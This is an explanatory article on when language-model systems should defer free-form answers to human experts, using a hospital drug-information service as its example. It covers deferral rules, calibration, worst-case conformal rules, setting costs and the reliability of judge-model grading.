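# Learning when language models should defer free-form answers to humans

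## What it means for a language model to defer an answer

In systems built on language models, deferral means sending a question, or part of an answer, to a human expert who then supplies or completes the reply. It is useful when a model's free-form answers are sometimes poor and an expert is available but has no time to answer everything. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that studies how to make this choice automatically. It developed around classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and much of its mathematics still assumes such a list. The expert is usually a person, but many experiments use a larger model or a simulated person instead.

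### A hospital pharmacy's question service

German regulations require every hospital pharmacy to answer doctors' questions about drugs. Most of the pharmacies examined in *Factors Determining Quality of Drug Information by Hospital Pharmacies* (Strobach, Chiriac and colleagues, 2024) fit this work around dispensing and compounding. *Clinical‐Pharmacological Drug Information Center of Hannover Medical School* (Heck, Stichtenoth and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a physician-led centre that does similar work. A doctor sends the centre a question by e-mail or through the hospital's information system. A junior physician or a clinical pharmacist searches the literature and writes a reply, a senior physician countersigns it, and the doctor receives it within one to three working days.

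In a hypothetical extension of the pharmacy example, a language model drafts a written answer to every incoming question. Either the draft goes to the ward unchanged or a pharmacist takes over.

A question sent to the Hannover centre can serve as an example throughout this discussion. A 69-year-old man with a transplanted liver had badly impaired kidneys (a filtration rate of 24 mL/min) and a carotid artery narrowed by 70%. He was taking cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, and five other drugs. His doctors had stopped his statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, because of his kidneys. They asked whether he could take a different statin with cyclosporine, and at what maximum dose. They also asked about PCSK9 inhibitors, another class of cholesterol drug, in patients with suppressed immunity. The centre advised against all statins and suggested a PCSK9 inhibitor, preferably evolocumab,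 with bempedoic acid as an alternative.

### Deferring, abstaining, asking and escalating

Suppose the model's draft proposes a low dose of a different statin, and the system withholds it. Several things can happen next, and researchers do not always distinguish between them.

If the system defers, the question goes to the pharmacist, who looks up the interactions and writes the reply. The system's performance depends on the answer the doctor gets, so a mistake by the pharmacist counts against the system as much as a mistake by the model.

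If the model abstains, the doctor reads something like "I can't recommend a statin for this patient", and nobody else receives the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. It formalises abstention as a number between 0 and 1, computed from how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response fit human values. The formula doesn't include a person who answers afterwards. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, counts both "I don't know" and a response that points out a problem in the question. Either may be the right response, but the patient still has no treatment plan. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) treats deferral, rejection and abstention as names for the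 same thing, so it is worth checking whether somebody actually answers next in any given system.

Asking the user is sensible when a fact is missing. If the doctors had left out the filtration rate, the pharmacist couldn't have answered either, because that number is kept on the ward. The Hannover staff contact the inquirer when important data on medication or other illnesses are missing. Wen and colleagues classify ambiguous and incomplete questions as cases for abstention, which makes sense if the only alternative is to guess. But in the pharmacy, the model could ask for the missing fact itself, so it would be wasteful to defer the question just to have the pharmacist ask. Whether asking or deferring works better in a given case has to be tested by experiment.

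The pharmacy could also pass the question to a larger language model and send out its answer. A chain of answerers, usually ordered from cheapest to most expensive, is called a cascade. In theory, this closely resembles deferral to a person. Rayan and Tewari define an expert as anything that predicts better than the first model and costs more to call, and they give a human and a large language model as examples. For the pharmacy, though, the two differ in practice. A larger model can supply a single token (a word or piece of a word) in the middle of a sentence and then hand the sentence back, but few pharmacists would agree to work this way. A pharmacist can open the patient's record or call the ward, while a larger model has only the same message the smaller one read, unless someone builds in that access.

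### Learning to defer, as it began with labels

The older approach is called rejection learning, which *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces back to work by Chow in 1970. A classifier may decline to classify, with a fixed penalty c each time. If the penalty for a wrong label is 1, the best policy is to classify only when the chance of being right is at least 1 − c. This policy doesn't depend on what happens to the rejected cases.

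Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a rejected case usually still needs a decision, and that whoever makes it will be better at some cases than at others. In their set-up, a model sees data and outputs either a prediction or PASS. After a PASS, an outside decision-maker decides, possibly using information the model never saw. The designers have no control over the decision-maker. They train the model to make the whole system's output good, whether the model or the decision-maker produced it.

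Mozannar and Sontag state the same idea for any number K of labels. There is a predictor h, an expert whose decision is m, and a rule r that equals 0 when the predictor answers and 1 when the expert does. The quantity to minimise is the average of

ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1[r(x) = 0] + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1[r(x) = 1]

where x is the input, y the true label, ℓ the cost of the predictor's answer and ℓ_exp the cost of the expert's. The brackets equal 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, so each case adds only the cost of whoever answered it. If cost simply means being wrong, the best rule defers when

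max over y of P(Y = y | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x).

The left side is the chance that the predictor's best label is right for this input, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right for the same input. The central idea of learning to defer is to compare the two.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them. If, to use invented figures, the model is right 60% of the time on such cases and the doctor 45%, the model should keep them, however unsure it is. Conversely, a model that is right 90% of the time should defer to a doctor who is right 97% of the time, if her time is free. If it isn't, the comparison must also count the cost of her time against deferring. For the same reason, where the doctor's decisions are biased against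 a group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group.

Rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer. Madras and colleagues show that if the decision-maker's loss is the same constant α on every example, then deferring incurs a loss of α plus any fixed penalty, and the two objectives coincide for a suitable choice of penalty. A rule based only on the model's confidence therefore loses nothing when the expert is equally good on every example. Much current work on language models goes further and assumes that the expert is always correct. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) does so for a language model backed by a pool of busy experts. The decision to defer then depends only on how often the model is right, the expert's time and the queue. This simplification is reasonable for studying queues, but in the pharmacy example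 the expert's accuracy matters too.

The original formulation also takes the expert's abilities into account when training the predictor. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate why with two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the cases fits both groups poorly. When trained together with the deferral rule, the classifier can fit the smaller group well because the expert handles the larger one.

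To make this trainable they treat "defer" as label number K + 1. The loss for one example is

−log p_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log p_defer(x)

where p_y and p_defer are the classifier's outputs for the true label and for deferring. Every example raises the output for the true label, and examples that the expert got right raise the output for deferring as well. At the optimum the output for each label is proportional to the probability of that label, and the output for deferring is proportional, by the same factor, to the expert's chance of being right. Picking the largest output therefore reproduces the comparison above. The method needs an extra output on the classifier and a training set in which each input comes with its true label and the expert's own decision.

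### What free text changes

This method does not work for the statin question, because there is no list of K replies to which "defer" could be added as another option. The loss also depends on whether h(x) equals y, and the model's paragraph will never match the Hannover paragraph word for word, however good it is.

A free-form answer can be worded in many acceptable ways, so exact equality is too strict a test of whether two answers are the same. Saketos and colleagues group equivalent answers together, which is manageable for their data of school mathematics problems, harder mathematics problems and multiple-choice medical questions. It is easy to tell whether two numbers are equal, but much less clear whether "avoid statins and consider evolocumab" is equivalent to "a PCSK9 inhibitor would be preferable, though data in transplant patients are limited". The advice is nearly the same, but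 only the second answer warns that the data are limited.

Quality also comes in degrees. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared replies by Hannover physicians with replies by ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023. Evaluators rated the quality of information from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They were asked to weigh scientific validity, completeness, usefulness for the decision, openness about uncertainty and several other criteria. A reply can be strong on some of these and weak on others, and there is no single correct way to combine them.

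Experts also disagree, sometimes because their sources conflict. Another Hannover question arose because the official product information for lercanidipine, a blood-pressure drug, forbids combining it with cyclosporine, while the cyclosporine document only advises against the combination and explains how to space the doses if it is unavoidable. Strobach and colleagues classify enquiries on a British scale whose top level covers those that have no clear answer and require professional judgement. For a classifier, P(M = Y | x) assumes a true label Y that the expert's answer either matches or doesn't. Enquiries at the top of the British scale may have a range of defensible answers instead of one true label.

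An answer can also be right in one part and wrong in another. A draft could contain most of the Hannover advice, including the correct recommendation of evolocumab, and still do harm by adding that a low dose of some other statin would also be acceptable. Sending the whole question to the pharmacist discards the correct part. Rayan and Tewari argue more generally that if the expert's cost grows with the length of the output, deferring all of it is wasteful when only some of it is inaccurate. One of their methods defers single tokens, and the other picks a point in the sequence and lets the expert finish from there. Neither fits the pharmacist's job perfectly, since she would more likely strike out a sentence and check the rest. Montreuil's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, still lists partial deferral and token-level routing in language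 models as ongoing work.

### The parts of a deferral system

Marking answers right or wrong is not enough for free text, so a system uses a grade from 0 to 1 for the quality of an answer, whoever wrote it. Strobach and colleagues score pharmacists' replies in a way that converts easily to such a grade. A panel chooses two to five essential points in advance, and blinded experts mark each point as present or absent. A reply with four of five points would get 0.8. They also use a stricter score, on which a reply passes only if it includes every essential point, so the same reply would get 0. A system built to raise the first score will defer different questions from one built to raise the second. Some systems leave the grading to a judge model, a language model that reads an answer and scores it.

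The system must decide whether to defer before the answer's true grade is known, and the grade may never be known. It has only signals, which are numbers available at that point that may help predict the grade. A common signal is agreement among repeated answers. Saketos and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to generate several answers to the same question, group the equivalent ones, and use the size of the largest group as the level of confidence. If the pharmacy's model drafts ten replies and eight advise against statins, the signal is eight out of ten.

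When eight out of ten drafts agree, the chance that the answer is right may not be 80%, because the drafts could all repeat the same mistake. Calibration is the match between predicted and observed quality. Among answers predicted to be right 80% of the time, 80% should turn out right. If the pharmacy's records showed that replies with eight agreeing drafts were right only 65% of the time, the prediction for those replies should be 65%. Saketos and colleagues build their system around learning the accuracy for each level of agreement from the questions that experts have reviewed.

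The router, which much of the literature calls a rejector, determines whether the model's answer goes out or the question goes to the expert. The router in Saketos and colleagues' system receives the confidence level and the state of the queue, but not the question or the answer, so it could not learn that the model is weak on transplant patients. Madras and colleagues describe a router that also receives the model's input, because the expert's errors may vary from case to case in ways the model's confidence does not reflect.

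The simplest router defers when the signal or the predicted grade falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 on the predicted grade, the statin draft at 0.65 goes to the pharmacist. Using a single threshold amounts to assuming that she is equally good at every question, as rejection learning does. To make the full comparison, a router also needs a predicted grade for her reply. Raising the threshold increases the deferral rate (the share of questions that reach her) and reduces the coverage (the share that the model answers). How high to set it depends on the deferral cost, which puts her time and the doctor's wait on the same scale as the grade.

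## Working out when deferring pays

In the simplest case, the threshold depends only on the penalty for sending out a wrong answer and the penalty for deferring. If the expert can make mistakes, or answers can be partly right, the same comparison needs more terms.

### Three versions of the rule

Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong and that the pharmacist is never wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, analyse this case for language models that can pass yes-or-no decisions to a person. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, w the cost of a wrong answer and d the cost of a deferral. Sending the answer costs (1 − p)w on average, because a right answer costs nothing. Deferring costs d every time. So deferring is cheaper when d < (1 − p)w, which rearranges to

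p < 1 − d/w.

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a deferral, the threshold for sending a draft is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A draft that is 70% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 deferrals, so the pharmacist should take the question. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.8 of a deferral, so the draft should go out.

This assumes that p is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if a model overestimates its chance of being right by a fixed amount, the effective threshold falls by the same amount and the average cost rises. Suppose the model reports 75% for drafts that are right only 65% of the time. A nominal threshold of 75% then lets through drafts with an expected error cost of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times the cost of a deferral.

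In their set-up the human's own choice defines the right answer, so the human cannot be wrong. A real pharmacist can. If she errs at rate q, deferring costs d + qw, and the condition becomes

p < 1 − q − d/w.

With q = 0.1 and the same costs, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%, so the draft that is 70% likely to be right should now go out. The pharmacist would be right 90% of the time, but an improvement of 20 percentage points is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times the cost of a deferral.

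*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule for a cascade of two classifiers. The second classifier should take over when its chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of using it. If that cost is zero, this is Mozannar and Sontag's comparison. A single threshold on the first model's confidence is enough when q is constant. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that it is also enough whenever ranking the questions by that confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the first model's advantage over the second. Otherwise the threshold has to change with q. In the pharmacy, it would be 65% for questions the pharmacist gets wrong 10% of the time and 45% for those she gets wrong 30% of the time.

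For free-form answers, the grade replaces the chance of being right. The deferral cost also has to be on the grade's scale, so let c = d/w. The system should defer when

expected grade of the model's answer < expected grade of the expert's answer − c.

If the only possible grades are 0 and 1, the expected grade is the chance of being right, so this rule becomes the previous one. *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) develops a version for numerical predictions, where errors also come in degrees. The loss from deferring to an expert is that expert's error plus a base penalty. The framework covers any bounded measure of error and any number of experts, so a pharmacy could list a junior pharmacist and a senior physician, each with an expected grade and a base penalty, and choose whichever option has the highest grade after subtracting the penalty. The paper's theory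 and experiments concern numbers, and error is much easier to measure in numbers than in text.

### Two drafts with the same average grade

Suppose the pharmacist's replies score 0.85 on average and deferring subtracts 0.10, so a deferred question is worth 0.75. The model has drafted answers to two questions. Answer A will certainly score 0.8, because it contains four of the five essential points and no false statements. Answer B will score 1.0 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, because it is complete unless the model has misunderstood a drug interaction.

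Both drafts have an expected grade of 0.8, so the system sends both. The pharmacist would score 0.05 higher on average, which doesn't justify the 0.10 cost of deferring.

The doctor may still consider B more dangerous, since an answer that earns 0 could injure the patient. The pharmacy can therefore subtract an extra 1.0 for every zero-grade answer, whoever wrote it. A is still worth 0.80, but B is now worth 0.80 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.60. If the pharmacist gives a zero-grade answer 2% of the time, deferral is worth 0.75 − 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.73, so only B goes to her. A penalty of about 0.28 is enough to bring B below deferral. The router now needs a prediction of how likely a zero is, as well as a predicted average, because A and B have the same average.

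If we mark each answer as a pass or a fail, we need to know the spread of the pharmacist's grades as well as their average. Suppose that 2% of her replies earn 0, 3% earn 0.5, 35% earn 0.8 and 60% earn 0.925, for an average of 0.85. With a pass mark of 0.7, A always passes, B passes 80% of the time and the pharmacist passes 95% of the time. With a pass mark of 0.9, A never passes, B still passes 80% of the time and the pharmacist passes only 60% of the time.

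| How the pharmacy values an answer | Answer A | Answer B | Deferral, after its cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Send both |
| Average grade, with an extra harm of 1.0 for a zero | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 | Defer B |
| Pass mark of 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Defer B |
| Pass mark of 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Defer A |

Raising the pass mark from 0.7 to 0.9 reverses both decisions, although the answers haven't changed. At 0.9, the pharmacy sends out the draft that is useless one time in five and defers the one that is reliably good. Converting grades to passes also changes the penalty for deferring from a tenth of a full grade to a tenth of a pass. A pharmacy that does this before setting its threshold has therefore made a choice about risk, perhaps without noticing.

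### Expected similarity to a true answer

The probabilities for A and B were simply given. For a real draft, the system has to estimate the expected grade without knowing the true answer. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start from the assumption that the value of an answer is its similarity to a hypothetical true one. The similarity measure, S, depends on the task. For a question I, the value of the best candidate answer y′ is

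max over y′ of E[S(y′, y; I)],

where E is the average over possible true answers y, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each. In practice the model writes several answers, and a program compares each candidate with the others as if each of those in turn were the true answer. The candidate with the highest average similarity is the one to send, and its average serves as the predicted grade.

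If S is 1 for equivalent answers and 0 for all others, the predicted grade is the level of agreement among the drafts. If eight of the ten statin drafts advise against all statins, the predicted grade is 0.8, provided the system sends one of those eight. If it sends a draft chosen at random, and the other two agree with each other, the prediction falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Wang and Holmes point out that the measure of uncertainty has to match how the system picks its answer.

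A graded S is useful when correct answers differ in their details. Wang and Holmes describe a model that always gives the same answer but justifies it with different facts each time. Few of its responses are strictly equivalent, so a method that counts equivalent responses would assign high uncertainty. In the pharmacy, ten drafts could all recommend evolocumab for different reasons. A measure based mainly on the recommendation would give them a high expected similarity.

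All of this relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that is confidently wrong will predict a high grade for itself. Wang and Holmes therefore propose a calibration test that doesn't require marking answers right or wrong. It groups questions by predicted value and checks whether the actual average, measured against reference answers, matches the prediction. They tested language models from 2024 on 1,000 questions sampled from each of five question-answering datasets, and used a judge model to rate similarity. Predictions from ten sampled answers were generally better calibrated than the models' direct estimates of their chance of being right. The exception was TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The models had instructions to answer in a single line, so the result may not hold for replies as long as the Hannover centre's.

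A low predicted grade alone is not a reason to defer. Suppose the model is evenly split between "avoid all statins" and "use a low dose of another statin", so its predicted grade is 0.5. If one fact in the patient's record would settle it, the predicted grade with that fact is 1.0. The difference of 0.5 is reducible uncertainty, the part that more information could remove. If instead the published evidence is divided and no available fact would settle it, the predicted grade stays at 0.5 and deferring wastes the pharmacist's time. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify a similar failure in cascades. When the labels for some inputs are random, both classifiers can only guess, but a confidence threshold still sends those inputs to the classifier that uses more compute.

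Wang and Holmes define reducible uncertainty as the expected loss of the best answer now minus the expected loss of the best answer after seeing further information. They estimate it by having the model generate the further information itself. They tested this on translation from English into Kurdish and Tamil, with 500 sentences for each language. The ordinary system used 4 example translations. For each test sentence, the model wrote 4 further examples, based on rewordings of the sentence, and then translated the sentence again using these as well. The program repeated this with different examples to estimate how much they would help. The sentences with the most reducible uncertainty went to a more expensive system, which used 128 real examples.

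With the two GPT-4o models, choosing sentences by reducible uncertainty consistently beat choosing them at random. Choosing by total uncertainty, which includes the part that no information can remove, did not always beat random choice. Reducible uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in more than 75% of resampled tests for five of the six combinations of model and language. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro on Kurdish.

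In this experiment, the "expert" was the same model with more examples, not a person. Wang and Holmes note that the same formula could cover clarifying questions, but the model would still have to generate the answers itself. If it is certain of something false, it will calculate that more information would change nothing, even though the pharmacist would correct the mistake. So the method helps to identify questions on which deferral is pointless, but a pharmacy would still have to estimate the pharmacist's expected grade from her past replies.

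### Guarding against the worst case

One way to make a system cautious is to add an extra penalty for zero-grade answers. Another is to work out, for each option, the best result it will match or exceed with probability 1 − α, and choose the option for which that result is highest. Here α is the tolerated chance of doing worse. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach, known in finance as value at risk.

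At α = 10%, answer A guarantees a score of 0.8, but answer B guarantees 0 because it fails 20% of the time, which is more than α allows. The pharmacist guarantees 0.8, or 0.70 after the deferral cost, so the system sends A and defers B. If α rises to 25%, B's failure rate is within the limit. B then guarantees 1.0, and the system sends both answers.

At α = 1%, the pharmacist's guaranteed grade is 0, like B's, because she gives a zero-grade answer 2% of the time. The deferral cost lowers hers to −0.10, so the system sends B, even though B is ten times as likely as her answer to get a zero. Once the chance of a bad result exceeds α, the rule doesn't account for how far it exceeds it. A penalty for each zero avoids this problem because the expected penalty grows with the chance of a zero.

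In practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so Kiyani and colleagues use a prediction set, which is a list of possible true outcomes. Conformal prediction builds such lists from past cases so that, if new cases resemble the old ones, the list contains the true outcome at least 1 − α of the time. The decision-maker then picks the action whose worst outcome on the list is best. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, if α is below 50%, this is the best policy against the least favourable data consistent with the list's guarantee. They also prove that, if the lists are well designed, this policy does as well as the best one for someone who knows all the probabilities and wants the highest average guarantee.

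The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when one action is risky. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical policy that is safe on average but not when it recommends surgery. Deferral has the same problem. Suppose a pharmacy tolerates bad answers to 5% of questions, and its system sends out 20% of its drafts and defers the rest to a pharmacist. If 17% of the drafts it sends and 2% of the pharmacist's replies are bad, the overall rate is 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2% = 5%, which meets the target even though roughly one in six of the drafts sent is bad. Zhu and colleagues require the guarantee to hold separately for each action. Their method can be conservative, falling back on a safe default in borderline cases. In the pharmacy, the default would presumably be deferral.

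*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) tests both expected-value and worst-case rules on free text. The system chooses between a model's own answers and never defers to a person. In the tutoring experiment, a model wrote 32 possible replies to a student who had made a mistake in mathematics. A smaller model estimated the probability that a teacher would use each of four strategies: focusing the student on the next step, probing the student's reasoning, telling the student the answer, or saying something generic. A judge model then rated how good each reply was and how well it fitted each strategy. The expected-value rule averaged these ratings, weighted by the strategies' probabilities. The worst-case rule used the lowest rating among the strategies in a prediction set with α = 5%.

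A separate model trained to recognise good teaching gave replies chosen by the expected-value rule an average score of 0.892, compared with 0.858 for ordinary sampled replies and 0.809 for replies chosen by the worst-case rule. The smaller model was right about the teacher's strategy only 47.3% of the time, so the prediction sets had to include about three of the four strategies on average. "Telling" and "generic" were in the sets more than half the time and tended to produce the lowest ratings. The worst-case rule therefore favoured replies that suited those two strategies, which meant giving away the answer or making generic remarks.

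In the peer-review experiment, the uncertain quantity was the score that a reviewer would give a paper, and three models each wrote 64 reviews per paper. The expected-value rule improved on ordinary sampling for all three models on both datasets. The worst-case rule usually helped too, but often by less, and in one case it made the reviews less actionable than sampled ones. On one dataset, Daheim and Gurevych varied the number of reviews to choose from between 16 and 192. Larger numbers improved the results of the expected-value rule but worsened those of the worst-case rule. Automated models did all the scoring, and the tutoring dialogues used simulated students, so the experiments don't show whether real students or authors would benefit.

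In a system that can defer, however, a wide prediction set would probably cause a worst-case rule to send most questions to the pharmacist, because almost any draft would look bad under some outcome in the set. For the pharmacy, an expected-value rule with an explicit penalty for harm seems a better starting point, as long as the estimated chance of harm is reasonably accurate.

### Setting the costs

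Subtracting a deferral cost from a grade assumes that the pharmacist's time, the doctor's wait and the patient's injury can all be measured on a single scale. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they treat the costs of errors and human review as known and fixed, although in practice these may be uncertain or depend on the context. For instance, the doctor waits longer when the pharmacist has a queue.

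For right-or-wrong answers, the pharmacy can skip putting a price on each of these and just decide how many deferrals it would accept to avoid one wrong answer. With a perfect expert, a ratio of 2 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 5 gives 80% and a ratio of 20 gives 95%. If the staff can agree only that the ratio is between 5 and 20, they still agree on what to do with every draft below 80% or above 95%. A wrong choice near the threshold also does little harm, since Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from each mistaken decision equals the difference in expected loss between deferring and answering. One ratio may not suit every question, because a wrong dose of cyclosporine is more serious than a wrong storage temperature. Mao and colleagues' framework allows for this by letting the cost of deferral vary with the question and the true answer.

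Treating harm to a patient as incomparably worse than a deferral, as some people will, doesn't mean that the pharmacist should answer everything. In the rule p < 1 − q − d/w, d/w shrinks towards zero as the harm from an error grows, and the threshold rises towards 1 − q. If she errs 10% of the time, the threshold can never exceed 90%, so a draft that is 95% likely to be right should still go out, unless the model's errors tend to be more harmful than hers.

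Another way to avoid setting a deferral cost directly is to limit the deferral rate. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, each limit corresponds to some deferral cost. Suppose the pharmacist can take 20 of the day's 100 questions. She should take the 20 on which she would improve the expected grade most. If she would improve it by 0.12 on the twentieth question and 0.11 on the next, the limit implies a deferral cost between 0.11 and 0.12. Whoever decided how many pharmacists to employ has in effect set that cost, perhaps without intending to.

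It is harder to say who should decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with a deferral, because the consequences fall on different people. The pharmacy pays for the pharmacist's time, the doctor waits and the patient bears the harm. Suppose the pharmacy considers one wrong answer as bad as 4 deferrals and the ward considers it as bad as 20. With a perfect expert, the pharmacy's threshold for sending a draft is 75% and the ward's is 95%, so they disagree about a draft that is 90% likely to be right. Averaging doesn't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on whether they average the ratios or the thresholds. The average ratio is 12, which gives a threshold of about 92%, so the draft would be deferred. The average threshold is 85%, so the draft would be sent.

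The mathematics can't resolve this disagreement because it assumes a single set of values. Kiyani and colleagues leave α and the value of each outcome to the user, and Wang and Holmes take the similarity measure as given. To introduce a threshold, the Hannover centre would have to decide which replies can go out without a senior physician's signature, and someone would have to be accountable for that decision. If nobody sets a threshold and the model is left to choose when to defer, its implicit threshold determines the trade-off. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found implicit thresholds from about 53% to over 90% among the eight models they tested.

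## Grading the model's answers and the expert's

The deferral rule compares the expected grades of the model's answer and the expert's. To estimate these grades, the pharmacy needs past questions that both the model and a pharmacist have answered, with a grade for each answer.

### The same questions, answered twice

The pharmacy can start with its archive, where the model can draft answers to old questions that pharmacists have already answered. But once the system is running, the pharmacist receives only the questions that the router defers, and her grades on those may not predict how well she would answer the rest. The pharmacy can fix this by also giving her a small random share of the questions that the model would otherwise answer.

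The pharmacist should write her reply before she sees the model's draft. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, cites evidence that graders drift towards a grade they have already seen. A draft could influence a pharmacist in the same way. The graders shouldn't know who wrote which answer, but removing the names may not be enough, because Nagl also reports that grades rise with length and legal jargon, and a language model can easily produce both.

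Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, came close to this design. They took 170 student questions from a Python course, 134 of which educators had answered at the time. An expert later wrote a reference answer to each of the 170. A judge model then scored the educators' replies and new answers by language models from 0 to 5 on how well they covered the reference answer's teaching points. The educators averaged 2.925 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335, or 0.585 and 0.667 on a scale from 0 to 1.

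The educators had replied under ordinary time pressure, which makes this the right comparison for deferral, since a deferred question would go to someone equally busy. But their average covers 134 questions and the model's covers 170. A router also has to learn which questions the educators answered better, and that can't be learned from either average.

### Five ways to grade one draft

Suppose the reference reply to the statin question is "Avoid all statins. Use a PCSK9 inhibitor, preferably evolocumab, or bempedoic acid as an alternative." The model's draft is "Avoid high-dose statins. Use a PCSK9 inhibitor, preferably evolocumab, or a low-dose statin as an alternative." The draft gets the main recommendation right but also offers a low-dose statin, which the Hannover centre advised against.

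The draft scores 0 on exact match. "No statin is suitable. Our first choice would be evolocumab; bempedoic acid is another option" would also score 0, even though it agrees with the reference, so the score doesn't distinguish a safe reply from a dangerous one.

Scoring by word overlap is worse, because it ranks the dangerous draft above the safe reply. The draft contains 12 of the 15 words in the reference and scores 80%, while the safe reply contains only 3 and scores 20%. Standard measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are more elaborate, but they also depend on shared wording. Van Mullem and colleagues rejected them because good answers to students vary in phrasing, structure and level of detail, and may solve the same problem in different ways.

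A judge model that compares each answer with the reference should treat the safe reply as equivalent, and it may well detect the low-dose statin. It is less reliable when an answer differs from the reference for a good reason. If another drug were equally defensible, a judge with only the Hannover reply as a reference might mark it wrong. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl found no study that had tested automatic graders on such alternatives.

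An itemised rubric lists what a good answer must contain. Suppose the pharmacy's rubric has four points: avoid all statins, use a PCSK9 inhibitor, prefer evolocumab, and mention bempedoic acid. The draft earns the second and third but recommends a low-dose statin, so its grade is 0.5. A reply that said only "Use a PCSK9 inhibitor, preferably evolocumab" would get the same grade, although it wouldn't lead anybody to prescribe a statin. The rubric therefore needs an item for harm, such as a rule that any recommendation of a statin reduces the grade to 0. It should also not penalise the same mistake twice. If the draft also gave a maximum dose for the statin, that would follow from the first error, and German examiners are not allowed to deduct for it again. Still, Nagl concludes that writing a rubric for the specific task improves agreement between judge models and human graders more than anything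 else does.

The fifth method is to ask several experts. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 means no grader error. Graders can still disagree when they have a reference answer. In a German study that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 mock exams using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

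Panels are expensive, so some projects use a second grader for only part of the data. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), five experts scored proofs from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme for each problem. Two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions, and the team flagged any pair of scores more than one point apart. The experts could consult an AI system's judgement, which might have biased both scores in the same direction.

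A panel's average grade can hide what its members think. If three pharmacists give the statin draft 0 because it is dangerous and two give it 0.5 because it is half complete, the average is 0.2, which none of them gave. The pharmacy should keep the individual grades.

A router has to estimate whether the pharmacist's reply is better than the model's by more than the deferral cost. Asking only which answer is better doesn't measure that difference, although it may rank answers more accurately than grading does. In a study Nagl cites, comparing answers in pairs recovered attorneys' ranking of answers at three quality levels better than rubric scores did.

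### How closely judge models agree with people

Grading thousands of answers by hand is rarely practical, so most training data will depend on a judge model. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in real exams. The solutions covered 14 problems, each with a step-by-step marking scheme. The researchers also had language models write 224 solutions in imitation of students, and the same human experts scored both sets.

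| Judge model | Same score as the expert: students' solutions | Same score as the expert: models' solutions | Off by 2 or more points: students' solutions | Off by 2 or more points: models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

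When a second person regraded 50 of the students' solutions, 82% of the scores were identical and none differed by two points or more, so the marking scheme didn't cause the large grading errors made by the judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Mao, Xu and colleagues then examined the 64 solutions on which the judge was off by at least two points. In 26 cases, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. The judge tended to reward solutions that looked roughly right. Newer models may do better, but finding out would require repeating the comparison.

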